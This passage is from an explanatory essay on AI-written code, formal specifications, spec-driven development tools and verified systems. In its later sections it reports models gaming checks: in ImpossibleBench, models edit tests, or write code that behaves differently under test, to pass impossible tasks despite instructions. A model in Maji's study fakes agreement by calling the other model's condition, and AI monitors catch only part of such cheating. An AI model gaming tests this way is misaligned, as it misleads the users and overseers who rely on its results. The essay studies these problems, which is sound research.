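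These figures apply to short functions whose comment determines exactly one result for every input. Sun and colleagues excluded comments that don't, which rules out most requests people type, including "remove duplicates".

In *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, Maji (2026) tested agreement on much less tidy text, the entry criteria for 96 clinical trials. One model translated the numerical criteria into a Dafny condition. A second model, given the same text but not the first model's thresholds, wrote a method to decide whether a patient qualifies. Dafny then checked whether the method always gave the same answer as the condition. If one model turns "over 18" into `age > 18` and the other into `age >= 18`, the proof fails.

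| Model writing the condition | Model writing the method | Agreed | Contradicted each other | One missed a criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | 59.3% | 26.4% | 14.3% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-4.1-mini | 53.0% | 19.3% | 27.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-nano | 14.3% | 24.2% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | GPT-5.4-mini | 34.4% | 42.7% | 22.9% |

A model thus disagreed with itself on four documents in ten, and the newest pair disagreed on almost two thirds. Some of this disagreement comes from the design, because the first model was told to follow the exact wording, while the second was told to consider the clinical purpose and infer thresholds that the text only implied. Two people given those instructions would also disagree at times. Maji had no correct answers to compare with, so nobody knows how often the models were right when they agreed, or which one was right when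 they didn't.

One of the agreements in the third row was fake. The second model had written a method that called the first model's condition, so the two couldn't differ. Dafny accepted the proof, and only a separate search of the code for that shortcut exposed it. Without that case, the agreement rate falls to 13.2%.

### Errors that all the versions share

Maji's first design had a more serious version of this problem. Both models received the same list of facts, which a program had extracted from the trial documents. Dafny's proof succeeded on the first attempt for 50 of 52 documents, and the condition rejected every deliberately altered version, as a good specification should. But if the list gave the wrong age limit, both models would use it and the proof would still succeed.

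Every check in this section compares one text with another, so none can detect an error that both contain. When Sun and colleagues tested Clover, they excluded programs in which the code, contract and comment had all been changed, partly because a consistent change to all three produces a correct program for a different task. Clover can't detect that the user didn't want that task.

If a model misreads "remove duplicates" and writes the code, contract, comment and tests from that misreading, the contract will accept the tests and reject altered outputs. The contract will also contain no contradiction, agree with the code and comment, and look like the request when translated into English. Using a different model to write some of these texts helps only if that model reads the request differently.

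The same misreading occurred in the collection that Lahiri tested. GPT-4 had written a verified Dafny program that keeps one copy of each number, but the task required removing every copy of any repeated number. The specification failed the first check because the tests came from the people who wrote the benchmark, and they intended the other reading.

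## Can a specification replace code as the text people maintain?

If the specification, the code and the tests all misstate the programmer's intent in the same way, software can't detect the error, so a person still has to read at least one of them. Many advocates of AI coding think people should read the specification. People would write, review and update it, and an agent would regenerate the code whenever the specification changed, much as a compiler regenerates machine code that people rarely read.

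Paltenghi and Chandra (2026), in *AfterVibe*, want specifications to become "the primary artifact of human authorship". They are concerned about *vibe coding*, in which a developer describes what they want in a chat and an agent writes the code. Afterwards, not even the developer fully understands the code, and the intent is recorded only in the chat transcript.

Others make the same claim for *spec-driven development*, in which someone writes a specification, usually in structured English, before a coding agent writes the code. *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development* (Böckeler, 2025) quotes two toolmakers. GitHub says of Spec Kit that "maintaining software means evolving specifications", and Tessl calls specifications rather than code the primary artifact. *An Introduction to Spec-Driven Development*, from the American insurer GEICO, calls code "generated output", and *Spec-Driven Development*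 (Piskala, 2026) calls it a secondary artifact. These statements describe an aim, and two of them come from companies with a tool to promote.

Brooker (2026) rejects the worry that maintaining a specification instead of code would bring back waterfall development, in which teams wrote all the requirements first and discovered late that they were wrong. Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, which makes Kiro, says that specifications are always incomplete and always changing. Developers still work in short cycles, he says, but revise the specification instead of the code.

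### The objection that a detailed specification is code

Gonzalez argues in *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026) that replacing code with a specification gains nothing. A document precise enough for an agent to reliably build a working program from it must, she says, be code or something very like code, such as highly structured English, so whoever writes it does the same work in a different notation.

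Gonzalez's example is Symphony, an OpenAI program that assigns tickets from a project tracker to coding agents. OpenAI publishes a specification for it and invites readers to have an agent build their own copy in any programming language. She found that much of this specification reads like code. It lists the fields of a database record with their types, gives formulas for scheduling, and repeats the configuration settings in a section whose stated purpose is to help a coding agent implement them quickly. Another section writes out the start-up procedure as a function, line by line.

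Gonzalez draws on Edsger Dijkstra, a computer scientist who argued against programming in natural language. Dijkstra accepted that instructing a machine in English would make the machine's work harder, but he doubted that it would make the person's work easier. Both have to communicate through the interface between them, and a looser interface can add work on both sides. He cited the history of mathematics, which he said stalled whenever it stayed verbal and advanced once people designed formal symbols.

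Gonzalez also followed OpenAI's suggestion and asked Claude Code to build Symphony in Haskell. The result had several bugs, which Claude fixed when she pointed them out. Even when it reported no errors, the program made no progress on a test ticket that only asked for a blank repository. The specification is already a sixth as long as OpenAI's Elixir implementation, and she expects it would have to be even longer to be reliable.

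This was one build, by one agent, in a language with comparatively few users. Gonzalez answers the last point by saying that an agent that struggles with Haskell can't generalise reliably beyond its training data. That may be true, but then the agent could have caused the failure, not the specification. Her other example has the same problem. She points out that most programs for reading YAML, a common format for configuration files, depart from its specification, even though it is extremely detailed and comes with a test suite. If people implement a detailed specification incorrectly, adding more detail wouldn't obviously help.

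She also complains that companies are adopting specifications to deliver faster, whereas writing one improves software when it makes people stop and think. She considers parts of the Symphony document AI-written "slop" that looks like a specification but has no understanding behind it.

### When is a specification shorter than the code?

Taken literally, the claim that a precise specification must resemble code is false. Two clauses specify sorting completely:

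```python
assert all(a <= b for a, b in zip(result, result[1:]))   # in order
assert Counter(result) == Counter(numbers)               # same elements
```

Neither clause gives any hint of how to sort, and the routine behind Python's own `sorted` takes hundreds of lines of C.

Gonzalez could reply that no programmer writes those hundreds of lines. They write `sorted(numbers)`, which is shorter than either clause. Tasks with a short specification and a long implementation are the ones already in libraries, so a larger share of the code a team still has to write consists of rules specific to that team.

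Symphony's rule for retrying after a failure is of that kind. In Python it would be:

```python
delay = min(10000 * 2 ** (attempt - 1), max_retry_backoff)
```

The delay is in milliseconds, and the default maximum is five minutes. The program waits 10 seconds after the first failure, then 20, 40, 80 and 160, and 300 after the sixth and every later failure. The same rule in English is "wait ten seconds after the first failure, double the wait after each further failure, and never wait longer than five minutes". The English version is easier to read aloud but no shorter. A tariff table is an even clearer example. If a supplier has negotiated 40 unrelated prices, any complete statement of what customers pay has to contain all 40.

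But a user may only need the delays to grow and never exceed five minutes. In that case, "retry with growing delays of at most five minutes" is the better specification, and Symphony's formula is too strict. Gonzalez shows that OpenAI's document reads like code, but she doesn't show that all of it had to be written that way.

So a specification can be much shorter than the code when the user would accept many different programs and it is easy to say what they have in common, but not when the user cares about many arbitrary details. The earlier examples fit this. "Remove duplicates" needed as much specification as code, and Garner's Allium specification for an inventory system was more than half as long as its Kotlin code. CodeSpeak's makers report specifications a fifth to a tenth as long as the code, partly because the specifications leave details to the model.

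Leaving details to the model causes more problems if people keep only the specification. The two clauses for sorting don't settle which of two orders with the same date comes first, or limit how long the sort may take. If a team keeps the code, these choices stay as they were when someone last looked at them. An agent that regenerates the code may choose differently, and customers may depend on the old behavior. Eisele observes in *When AI Writes the Code, Specifications Need an Exit Strategy* that even a mistake can become a contract with users once the software has behaved that way for three years.

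Dijkstra was defending formal notation against English, so his argument counts only against specifications written in English, such as a 3,000-word description of a payment system. It doesn't apply to a Dafny contract for the same system, because postconditions are formal notation.

### Rebuilding code from a recovered specification

AfterVibe is the most direct test of whether an English specification can stand in for code. Paltenghi and Chandra don't ask developers to write one. They recover it from a finished coding session and then check whether another agent can rebuild the code from it:

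1. A model reads the conversation and the resulting code change and writes the specification. It covers the purpose of the change, the design decisions that matter, and *undiscoverable facts*, which are names, limits and rules that nobody could work out from the existing codebase. A list of required behaviours follows.
2. Without using the specification, a model also extracts yes-or-no questions about the program's behaviour, 10.5 per task on average, and the test commands that the developer ran.
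3. A fresh agent receives the specification and the codebase as it was before the change, and makes the change again.
4. The rebuilt code gets up to 3 points for passing the tests, up to 2 for the behaviour questions, and 1 if a model judges that it fits the original intent as a whole.

One of the sessions was a rewrite of a tool that deletes a customer's leftover records. The change was over 100,000 characters long and the specification under 10,000. Code rebuilt from the specification scored 6 out of 6, compared with 0.5 for code rebuilt from the summary that the developer had written for reviewers. The summary named the main ideas but left out, for example, that the tool must report a failed read differently from a failed deletion, so the agent merged the two. The specification lists the exact codes, which, like the tariff, can't be shortened: 0 if the record doesn't exist, 1 if the tool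 deleted it, 2 if the deletion failed and 3 if the read failed.

Paltenghi and Chandra evaluated the method on 72 changes from one week of coding sessions at Meta, 68 of which produced a complete score. They also varied how much detail the specification contained:

| Text given to the rebuilding agent | Average length in characters | Share of the change's distinctive names and values it copies | Average score (of 6) |
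|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's summary for reviewers | 2,129 | not given | 4.23 |
| Very short specification | 2,117 | 24% | 4.81 |
| Standard specification | 6,960 | 39% | 5.06 |
| Specification that keeps file paths and code snippets | 11,836 | 63% | 5.55 |

The very short specifications did better than developers' summaries of the same length, so choosing the right facts helps even without more text. The standard specifications were five to six times shorter than the changes, close to the ratio for Symphony. Adding material from the code raised the score further, as Gonzalez would predict. Paltenghi and Chandra attribute much of that gain to copying, because it was largest on the point for matching the original as a whole.

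Although the rebuilds averaged 5.06 out of 6, only 54% passed all three kinds of check, so a team that had deleted its code and kept the specifications would have got something different back in nearly half the cases. The tests also inflate the average, because they carry half the points and are easy to pass. For 58% of the tasks, the unchanged code already passed them, so an agent that did nothing would average at least 1.7 points. The behaviour questions were much better at distinguishing the old code from the changed code, and the old code did not pass all of them for any task.

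The rebuilding agent may also have had help from the change's tests. Paltenghi and Chandra tell the model that writes the specification to leave out tests because they are already in the working directory. If the agent could read them, it had a second statement of what the code should do.

Paltenghi and Chandra also report a score of 5.74 after *strengthening*. In this process, a model compared each unsuccessful rebuild with the original code and rewrote the specification to reduce the differences, for up to three rounds. Thirty-one specifications went through the first round, 19 through the second and 11 through the third. Each task's final score was the best from all its attempts. Scores vary between rebuilds even when the specification stays the same, so picking the best of up to four attempts would have raised the average somewhat without any rewriting. The experiment included no comparison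 to show by how much.

Repeated rebuilds were a poor way to find gaps in the specification, because the agent tended to fill a given gap with the same wrong guess each time. Two failed rebuilds from the same specification were almost as similar in text as two successful ones, averaging 0.86 and 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1. A different model might guess differently, but the study used only one.

AfterVibe shows that a model that has seen finished code can often describe it well enough for another agent to write it again, but not that a person could have written that description beforehand. Paltenghi and Chandra treat whatever the developer accepted in the session as the requirement, so if the agent misread the request and the developer didn't notice, the specification will record the misreading. They leave to future work whether people can review these specifications in place of code.

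### Kiro, Spec Kit and Tessl

Spec-driven tools instead produce the specification first. In Kiro, the developer types a request and an agent turns it into three documents. The requirements document consists of *user stories* ("As a customer, I want to send money to another account") with acceptance criteria, the design document describes the technical solution, and the third document lists the coding tasks. Kiro's *From chat to specs* presents the documents as checkpoints where colleagues can correct the plan before any code exists. It also says that an agent works better from these files than from a long exploratory chat, which takes up space in the model's working memory.

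Spec Kit has more steps. The team first writes a *constitution*, a list of principles that every change must respect. For each change, the agent then drafts a specification, a plan and a list of tasks before writing the code. The critical essay *Spec Kit Is Free, Waterfall Was Too* still calls this sequence obviously better than handing an agent one paragraph and hoping it has judgement.

Tessl is the most ambitious. According to Böckeler, each of its specifications corresponds to one code file, which is marked as generated and not to be edited.

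These tools differ in what happens to the specification after the code is finished. Böckeler, who works at the consultancy Thoughtworks, distinguishes three levels:

| Level | What happens to the specification | Who edits the code |
|---|---|---|
| Spec-first | The team writes it for one task and may then discard it | People and agents |
| Spec-anchored | The team keeps it and updates it with later changes | People and agents |
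| Spec-as-source | It becomes the only text that people edit | Agents only |

Specifications are meant to replace code only at the last level, spec-as-source. Every approach Böckeler found was at least spec-first, but many were vague about what should happen afterwards. She judged Kiro mostly spec-first when she tried it in September 2025. Tessl was aiming for spec-as-source.

Böckeler had a discouraging experience with the tools. My Weird Prompts' *Specs First, Code Second* recounts one case in which Kiro turned a bug fix into four user stories with 16 acceptance criteria. Spec Kit produced so many documents that she concluded she would "rather review code than all these markdown files". (Markdown is the plain-text format these tools use.) The agents also made mistakes despite the documents. One agent read research notes that described existing classes and created the classes again, while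 another went much too far in applying a rule from the constitution.

She also draws a parallel with model-driven development, an earlier attempt to generate software from diagrams and other models. It never caught on for business applications because the models were less clear than plain requirements and less flexible than code. Language models remove some of its obstacles, such as the rigid notation and the custom-built generators, but unlike those generators, they can give different output for the same input. Böckeler fears that spec-as-source could combine the inflexibility of model-driven development with the unpredictability of language models.

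*Putting Spec Kit Through Its Paces* (2025), from the software consultancy Scott Logic, reports a similar result. A developer rebuilt a feature of a hobby app, got "a sea of markdown documents", waited a long time for the agent and doubted whether the method was practical. Böckeler and Scott Logic's developer both tried a new tool on small pieces of work, which suit these workflows least, and the tools have changed since.

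By mid-2026 Böckeler had become less interested in the specification itself. On a Thoughtworks podcast with Laura Tacho, who had recently joined Amazon Web Services, she said the word "spec" was still "super fuzzy", since it can mean a longer prompt or 50 files. Both thought the workflow of planning before coding mattered more than the document, and Böckeler added that no single workflow suits every bug and feature. She also said that when the specification in her own projects covered only what the software should do and left the technical solution to the agent, the agent sometimes added a database and sometimes didn't.

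### Who reads the specifications?

The best data on everyday practice come from Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*. They interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom had built tools for spec-driven development, analysed 99 Reddit posts and comments, and collected 470,795 specification files from public GitHub projects. Most of their measurements use only the 266 popular projects whose developers had worked on the specifications repeatedly.

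For specifications to replace code as the text people maintain, people have to write and review them. But agents drafted most of the specifications, and most of the interviewees who used tools built by others read the specifications only in part or had another agent check them. In the 266 projects, 98.3% of specification files with a recorded history had a single author, and bots wrote 68.5% of the line-by-line comments on them. These figures exclude discussions outside GitHub.

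Many of the specifications also contained implementation detail, although toolmakers told Agarwal and colleagues that a specification should state what to build and leave the technical solution to other documents. A language model classified 77.6% of a sample of 1,000 files as containing such detail. Three quarters of those named particular classes, functions, file paths, data structures or library versions. Some interviewees added detail because they didn't trust the agent with a difficult task, and others because the agent had no way to know about an internal system. This supports Gonzalez's observation that specifications become more like code when people need them to work, though interviewees who trusted the agent more included less detail.

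Student projects show how little human writing can go into a specification. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) reports 27 prompts, from eight projects, in which students asked an agent to write one. The median prompt had 120 words, and the shortest was "you can write the spec". One student used 66 words to request a specification for each part of an entire application. The resulting documents looked complete, with 91% stating what to build and why and 86% including acceptance criteria. But anything in them that wasn't in the prompt or the codebase was the agent's guess. Students added 14% of the specifications in the same commit as the code they describe, so it isn't clear that these guided the code.

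InfoQ's *When Spec-Driven Development Pays Off* (2026) reports a small experiment that tested whether a specification helps people review code. Five experienced reviewers each examined two AI-written banking services, one with a specification and one with only a list of the service's functions. The specification included 20 named rules, for example that transfers neither create nor destroy money. The two services had 11 and 10 known faults.

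| Measure | With the specification | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Faults found | 52.5% | 51.8% |
| Findings that cite a specific requirement | 81% | 0% |
| Time per review in minutes | 48 | 27 |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 4.2 | 3.4 |

Reviewers with the specification took almost twice as long and found no more faults. The study presents the second row as the real benefit, because citing an agreed rule settles whether the behaviour is a fault. Reviewers without the specification kept writing that they couldn't tell whether something was intended. Their 0% is true almost by definition, since they had no rules to cite. In 90 further reviews, language models found about 38% of the faults both with and without the specification.

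The experiment had only five reviewers. The article reports p = 0.043 for the differences in time and in citing requirements, but that value comes from an approximation, and with five pairs the exact test can't give a p-value below 0.0625. The reviewers also read the code in both conditions, so the experiment didn't test reading a specification instead of the code.

### Is it the document that helps?

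Most of Agarwal and colleagues' interviewees said specifications made agents more reliable, but they couldn't separate this effect from improvements in the models over the same months. A team on Reddit compared the two approaches and found that working from specifications used two to three times as many tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for) and took about twice as long. After months of use, the team "couldn't prove it improved the code".

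Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the developer may benefit more from a specification than the agent does. Writing down a goal, or correcting an agent's draft of it, makes people notice what they haven't decided. One interviewee said that writing a specification clarifies the objective "even to yourself". If that is the main benefit, any habit of planning first should help about as much, and it would matter little whether anybody kept the document. The researchers propose an experiment in which developers write specifications, some of which the agent never sees.

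Something similar may be true of models. In the InfoQ article's tests, two strong models wrote simple functions correctly 59% of the time when they wrote the code directly, 92% when they wrote a specification first, and 95% when they only reasoned about unusual cases first. On these tasks the specification seems to have helped by making the models think. A weaker model had more room to benefit on a harder task, the banking service. Its success rate was 24% whether it wrote the code directly or wrote a specification and code together, but 45% when it wrote the specification and then implemented it in a separate step. That comparison rests on four runs (p ≈ 0.18), and the second step also gave the model another pass at the problem. WiseSpec's gains are open to the same doubt.

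### When the code and the specification disagree

Anyone who maintains a specification has to keep it consistent with the code. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (Díaz, Gayoso and colleagues, 2026) includes this requirement in its definition. By that definition, a team practises spec-driven development if every significant planned change starts from a written specification, the team stores and reviews the specification like code, each piece of code can be traced back to it, and the specification takes precedence whenever the two disagree. The team must then regenerate the code or openly amend the specification, and never quietly edit either one.

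Díaz and colleagues expect teams that do this to produce more consistent code, review it faster and hand work over more easily. They say nobody has tested these predictions yet, and they rely mainly on blog posts, talks and vision papers because little peer-reviewed research exists. They also warn that the discipline "collapses from within" if code and specification diverge unnoticed.

Most people whom Agarwal and colleagues interviewed had seen the specification and the code diverge. The researchers call it *implementation drift* when the agent departs from the specification while writing the code, for example by making sessions expire after 60 minutes when the specification says 30. They call it *spec decay* when the code was right at first, but somebody later changes the limit to 60 without updating the specification. Putting implementation details in the specification makes decay more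 likely, because a detail such as a function's name can change while the behaviour stays the same.

The files on GitHub suggest that teams seldom update their specifications. In the 266 projects, 81.5% of the files had only one recorded commit. This is partly because of how the files are stored and tracked. OpenSpec, which accounts for most of the sample, stores every change as a new document and later moves it to an archive, and the researchers' method lost a file's history when it moved. A specification also doesn't need an update if the behaviour hasn't changed. The figure is therefore consistent with specifications going out of date, but it doesn't show how many have.

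Most toolmakers told Agarwal and colleagues that they keep a living specification, which they revise as the system changes. Some users of the tools did the same, others only added a new document for each change, and a few discarded the specification once the code was done. OpenSpec has a command that compares finished code with the specification for the change, but the researchers found no evidence of tools that keep checking after that. Some interviewees had built their own checks, including one whose checking agent worked about half the time.

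Eisele thinks teams should stop trying to keep specifications and code in sync. After six months of spec-driven work, he writes, a team may have a second system of requirements, designs, plans and reports, most of them weeks out of date. Agents give more weight to the code than to these documents and eventually fail to update them. He recommends a short *change brief* that states the purpose of the next change, its limits, the open decisions and the tests it must pass. When the change ships, the team deletes most of the brief and moves whatever has to last into a form that the software enforces, so that a violation causes an error. For example, a rule about valid data becomes a database constraint, and a rule about access becomes an access policy.

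O'Reilly's *The Right Amount of Spec for Agentic Development* adds that old specifications can do harm. An agent that finds a plan from three sessions ago next to the current code can't tell which to follow, and may try to follow both. The article recommends shrinking a specification as the code and tests take over, until it holds only what code expresses badly, such as business reasons, safety limits and things the software should deliberately not do. It recommends less specification for exploratory work, more for routine data handling, and the most where one agent's output becomes another's input.

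Eisele cites studies of narrower questions, such as how to repair ambiguous requirements, but neither he nor the O'Reilly article measures how teams fare when they work this way, so they can't refute Díaz and colleagues. The advice from Eisele and the O'Reilly article suits the contracts and tests described earlier better than long English documents, since a verifier rejects code that no longer meets its contract, whoever changed it. But like the checks that Agarwal and colleagues' interviewees had built, a failed proof or test can only reveal a mismatch, such as 60 minutes in the code and 30 in the specification, and somebody has to remember which one the customer asked for.

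## Does code that meets its specification do what was wanted?

A verifier can keep code consistent with its contract through years of changes, but code that passes every proof can still disappoint the user. The proof may depend on a false assumption about the network or the disk. An AI model may have met the contract in a way nobody wanted. Or the contract may leave out something the user cares about, perhaps because nobody knows how to specify it.

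### False assumptions about the surroundings

Every proof about a program depends on assumptions, such as how a network delivers messages or what a crash does to a half-written file. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) looks for places where such assumptions fail in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep copies of the same data on several servers. The developers of each system had written a machine-checked proof of its most difficult part, the protocol that keeps the copies consistent.

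The search took more than eight months. Fonseca and colleagues read the code and documentation for hidden assumptions, ran the servers while a tool duplicated messages and interrupted disk writes, and checked whether a bug in one system also occurred in the others. They found 16 bugs:

| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The layer between the verified part and the network, disk and memory | 11 | The server erases its old backup before it has saved the new one, so a crash in between loses data |
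| Specification | 2 | No clause forbids carrying out the same request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | The build tool reports success after the prover has crashed |

Fonseca and colleagues looked specifically for protocol bugs in the verified systems and found none. Such protocols are hard to get right, and a sample of one year's bug reports for four widely used systems without proofs included 12 protocol bugs. The researchers warn against comparing the totals, because the systems without proofs are much larger and have far more users, but the proofs seem to have worked for the parts they covered.

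One of Chapar's bugs occurred despite a valid proof. In an example, one user saves "NA" under some name and then replaces it with a question. A second user reads the question and saves a reply. A third user who sees the reply should also be able to see the question. Chapar's algorithm guarantees this if the network delivers every message exactly once, but its servers used UDP, which can lose or duplicate messages. If the "NA" message arrived again after the question, the server overwrote the question with "NA", and the third user saw the reply without the question.

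Verdi's proof didn't cover memory use, so even a function generated from the verified code could crash. The function built a list by calling itself once for each item, which used up the memory available for such calls when one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind the others.

IronFleet's specification didn't require its server to avoid carrying out the same request twice. A customer whose request gets no answer has to send it again, and if the server had already carried out the first copy, a bank transfer could happen twice. The server did guard against this, but Fonseca and colleagues disabled the guard by changing seven lines, and the altered server still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the gap and didn't consider it a bug, because their definition of consistency didn't include this guarantee.

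A bug in the build tool could have invalidated any proof. When the prover crashed, the tool read only the first of two messages and reported that the program had passed, even if the program contained a false assertion. The prover that came with IronFleet crashed whenever it started because the developers had packaged it with the wrong libraries.

Fonseca and colleagues attribute the absence of protocol bugs to redundancy. A verified part fails only if there is a mistake in the code and a matching mistake in the specification or the verifier. This protection is weaker when one model writes both the code and the specification, because a single misreading can produce both mistakes.

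People wrote all three systems, and no comparable study of AI-written verified software seems to exist yet. There is some reason to expect faults in the same places. Garner's inventory system failed its first load test because of a gap between its separately specified components. Verdi uses the Raft protocol, whose core design has a formal specification. Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* argues that a program based on Raft is only as reliable as its authors' assumptions, whether the authors are people or LLMs. Antithesis sells software testing, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but Fonseca and colleagues reached a similar one. They wrote tests for the specifications, the tools and the unverified layer that can detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

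### Code written to pass the check

*Specification gaming* is behaviour that satisfies a specification but defeats its purpose. In the notation used for intent, the program p is in ⟦s⟧ but not in U because it was produced with only ⟦s⟧ as the target.

A weak specification does little harm if the programmer is trying to do what the user wants. The first Dafny contract for the bank transfer accepted a method with an empty body, but nobody who meant to write a transfer would leave the body empty. A model may do so if its training rewarded it for passing checks, because an empty body is the shortest code that passes.

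Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured this tendency by having a model alter the tests in LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench tasks to contradict the written descriptions. In one version, a single test expects a wrong answer, for example that 7 is not a prime number. In the other, two tests contradict each other. The researchers told the coding model not to change the tests, and to stop and explain if it found them flawed. A model could pass only by departing from the description, so they call its pass rate the *cheating rate*.

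OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one wrong test and 54% of those with contradictory tests. On the shorter LiveCodeBench problems, it passed only 2.9% of those with one wrong test. Anthropic's models cheated mostly by editing the tests, while OpenAI's used a wider range of tricks, including writing code that behaved differently when tested.

The rates for SWE-bench may be somewhat too high. To confirm that a task was impossible, Zhong and colleagues checked that the official solution failed the altered tests. But SWE-bench's descriptions come from bug reports, which can be vague, so a test can contradict the official solution without contradicting the description. Tests that contradict each other mostly avoid this problem. However, in one of the paper's examples, an error message has to match two different names, and a message that mentions both would pass without trickery.

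Zhong and colleagues then tried to reduce the cheating, using the tasks with contradictory tests:

| Change | Tasks | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict instructions instead of loose ones | LiveCodeBench | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| | LiveCodeBench | o3 | over 85% | 33% |
| | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| | SWE-bench | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| An option to stop and ask for a person | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
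| | SWE-bench | o3 | 49% | 12% |

Strict instructions to stop if the tests were flawed, and not to shape code to pass them, nearly eliminated GPT-5's cheating on short problems but had much less effect on larger ones. Letting the model ask a person to step in worked well for OpenAI's models but much less well for Claude Opus 4.1.

Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost nothing, but the models then solved fewer of the ordinary tasks. Letting them read but not edit the tests was a compromise that stopped one kind of cheating. Letting the models try repeatedly with feedback raised their average success rate on ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, but it also raised their average cheating rate from 33% to 38%. This matters for verified code too, since people usually produce it by returning the verifier's errors to the model until the proof succeeds. All the models are from 2025, so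 the exact rates are probably out of date.

These experiments don't show whether a stronger specification reduces gaming, because the researchers varied only the instructions, the access to tests and the number of attempts. Requiring a proof should at least block the simplest trick, because code that hard-codes answers to three test inputs can pass those tests but can't satisfy a postcondition that covers every input. Models can still exploit gaps in the specification or try to get round the verifier, as one of Maji's models did with its fake agreement.

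A second model can also check for cheating afterwards. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, AI monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench, where the changes were more complex.

### Side effects

A postcondition states what must become true. Users usually also want everything else to stay the same, but they rarely think to ask for it. The password script in Councilman and colleagues' test could therefore satisfy its specification and still change settings nobody had mentioned.

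In the Dafny contract for the bank transfer, the clause `modifies a, b` protects every account except those two. Suppose that each account also records its owner:

```dafny
class Account {
  var balance: int
  var owner: string
}
```

The same clause now lets the method move 30 from `a` to `b` and also make the receiver the owner of both accounts. It permits changes to any field of `a` and `b`, and no postcondition mentions the owner. A narrower clause names the fields that may change:

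```dafny
  modifies a`balance, b`balance
```

With this clause, Dafny rejects any line in the method that assigns a value to an owner, even if the value is the same as before.

But the clause protects only the objects in the program's own memory. If the method also emails both customers, it has to call an outside function, and Dafny relies on the contract the programmer wrote for that function. If the contract lists no changes, Dafny accepts the call, however many emails the function sends. Most of the bugs in Fonseca and colleagues' study came from the same kind of unchecked assumption.

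A `modifies` clause can also be too strict. A bank that wants a log of every transfer has to add the log to the clause, or the verifier will reject code that writes to the log. Astrogator has no such limits, so users don't have to list every harmless side effect, but it can let through side effects they would have refused.

### Security, usability and changes of mind

Some security requirements concern more than one run of the program. Suppose a bank's login page responds to a failed attempt with "wrong password" if the name belongs to a customer and "unknown user" if it doesn't. Each message is true, so a contract that requires an accurate explanation accepts both. But the difference between them lets outsiders find out who has an account. To prevent this, the specification has to compare two runs:

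```
for all names u and v, and any password p that is wrong for both:
    login(u, p) == login(v, p)
```

Requirements on several runs at once are called *hyperproperties*. No single run can violate this one, so a runtime check that looks at one call at a time can't enforce it, and neither can an ordinary postcondition, which relates one input to one output. A verifier can treat two copies of the program as a single program with two inputs, but this makes the proof harder. The requirement also covers only the message, so outsiders can still tell who is a customer if the page takes longer to respond to customers.

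Another reason usability is difficult to specify is that it depends on the people who use the program. A verifier cannot prove that a page is easy to use, but a team can specify a substitute, such as "customers can reach every function within three clicks". A page with 200 buttons that puts every function one click away meets this requirement, but few people would find it easy to use. The guarantees for Midspiral's booking app avoid the problem by leaving out the user interface.

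People also form some of their wishes only when they see the result. Someone who asks for a list of names in alphabetical order may have no opinion about where "de la Cruz" belongs until they find it under D. Until then, U isn't settled, so even a perfect translator couldn't write a specification equal to it. Questions about particular cases, like TiCoder's, can prompt the user to decide earlier, but only if one of the questions involves such a name. Code can therefore meet a specification that the user once approved but no longer would.

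### Can proof make AI systems safe?

Some AI safety researchers want to use proof to control AI systems themselves, not just the code they write. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that testing can't provide enough assurance for powerful systems, because testers can miss serious failures and a system might behave differently when it detects a test. They propose that such systems should come with a quantitative guarantee, which requires three things:

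- a *safety specification*, which describes mathematically which effects on the world are acceptable;
- a *world model*, which predicts how the system's outputs affect the world;
- a *verifier*, which proves that the outputs meet the specification if the world model is right, or gives an upper limit on the probability that they don't.

A contract for ordinary code relates an input to an output, but a safety specification also has to cover the output's consequences, which is why Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal needs a world model. This model can be simple for some tasks, such as translating a program from C to Rust, one of their examples. The specification is that both versions behave alike and the Rust version is free of certain kinds of security flaws, and the world model consists of the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do. For a household robot or a system that gives medical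 advice, the model has to include people.

The guarantee is only as good as the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification in the model will meet it in reality for n steps with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is 1 in 1,000, this gives at least 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. Getting 99% for 1,000 steps would require an ε of about 1 in 100,000. Chapar's assumption about the network was also a world model, and it was wrong whenever a message arrived twice.

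One objection is that harm can't be specified. A standards document defines which messages a parser should accept, but no document defines harm in this way. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss the problem themselves, using the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice turns out to be harmful can depend on many kinds of facts, so the world model would have to be very detailed. Requiring the chatbot never to give advice that it *believes* to be harmful would avoid this, but it is difficult to find out what a neural network believes. People also disagree about what counts as harm in borderline cases.

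A measurable substitute for harm may work in normal situations but fail when a capable system optimises for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. The page with 200 buttons is a small example. Dalrymple and colleagues try to limit the problem by requiring a specification that a system can satisfy completely, unlike a reward that it can always increase. The system then has less reason to push a measure to extremes. But if the specification is too weak, some harmful outputs will still satisfy it.

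Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to symbols, not the physical world. Engineers used a verification tool to guarantee that the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars was free of certain faults. But according to an analysis that Dickson cites, programming failures account for about 20% of the total risk on Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave about 80%. Dickson also doubts that anyone can define misinformation for a verifier, since a genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context.

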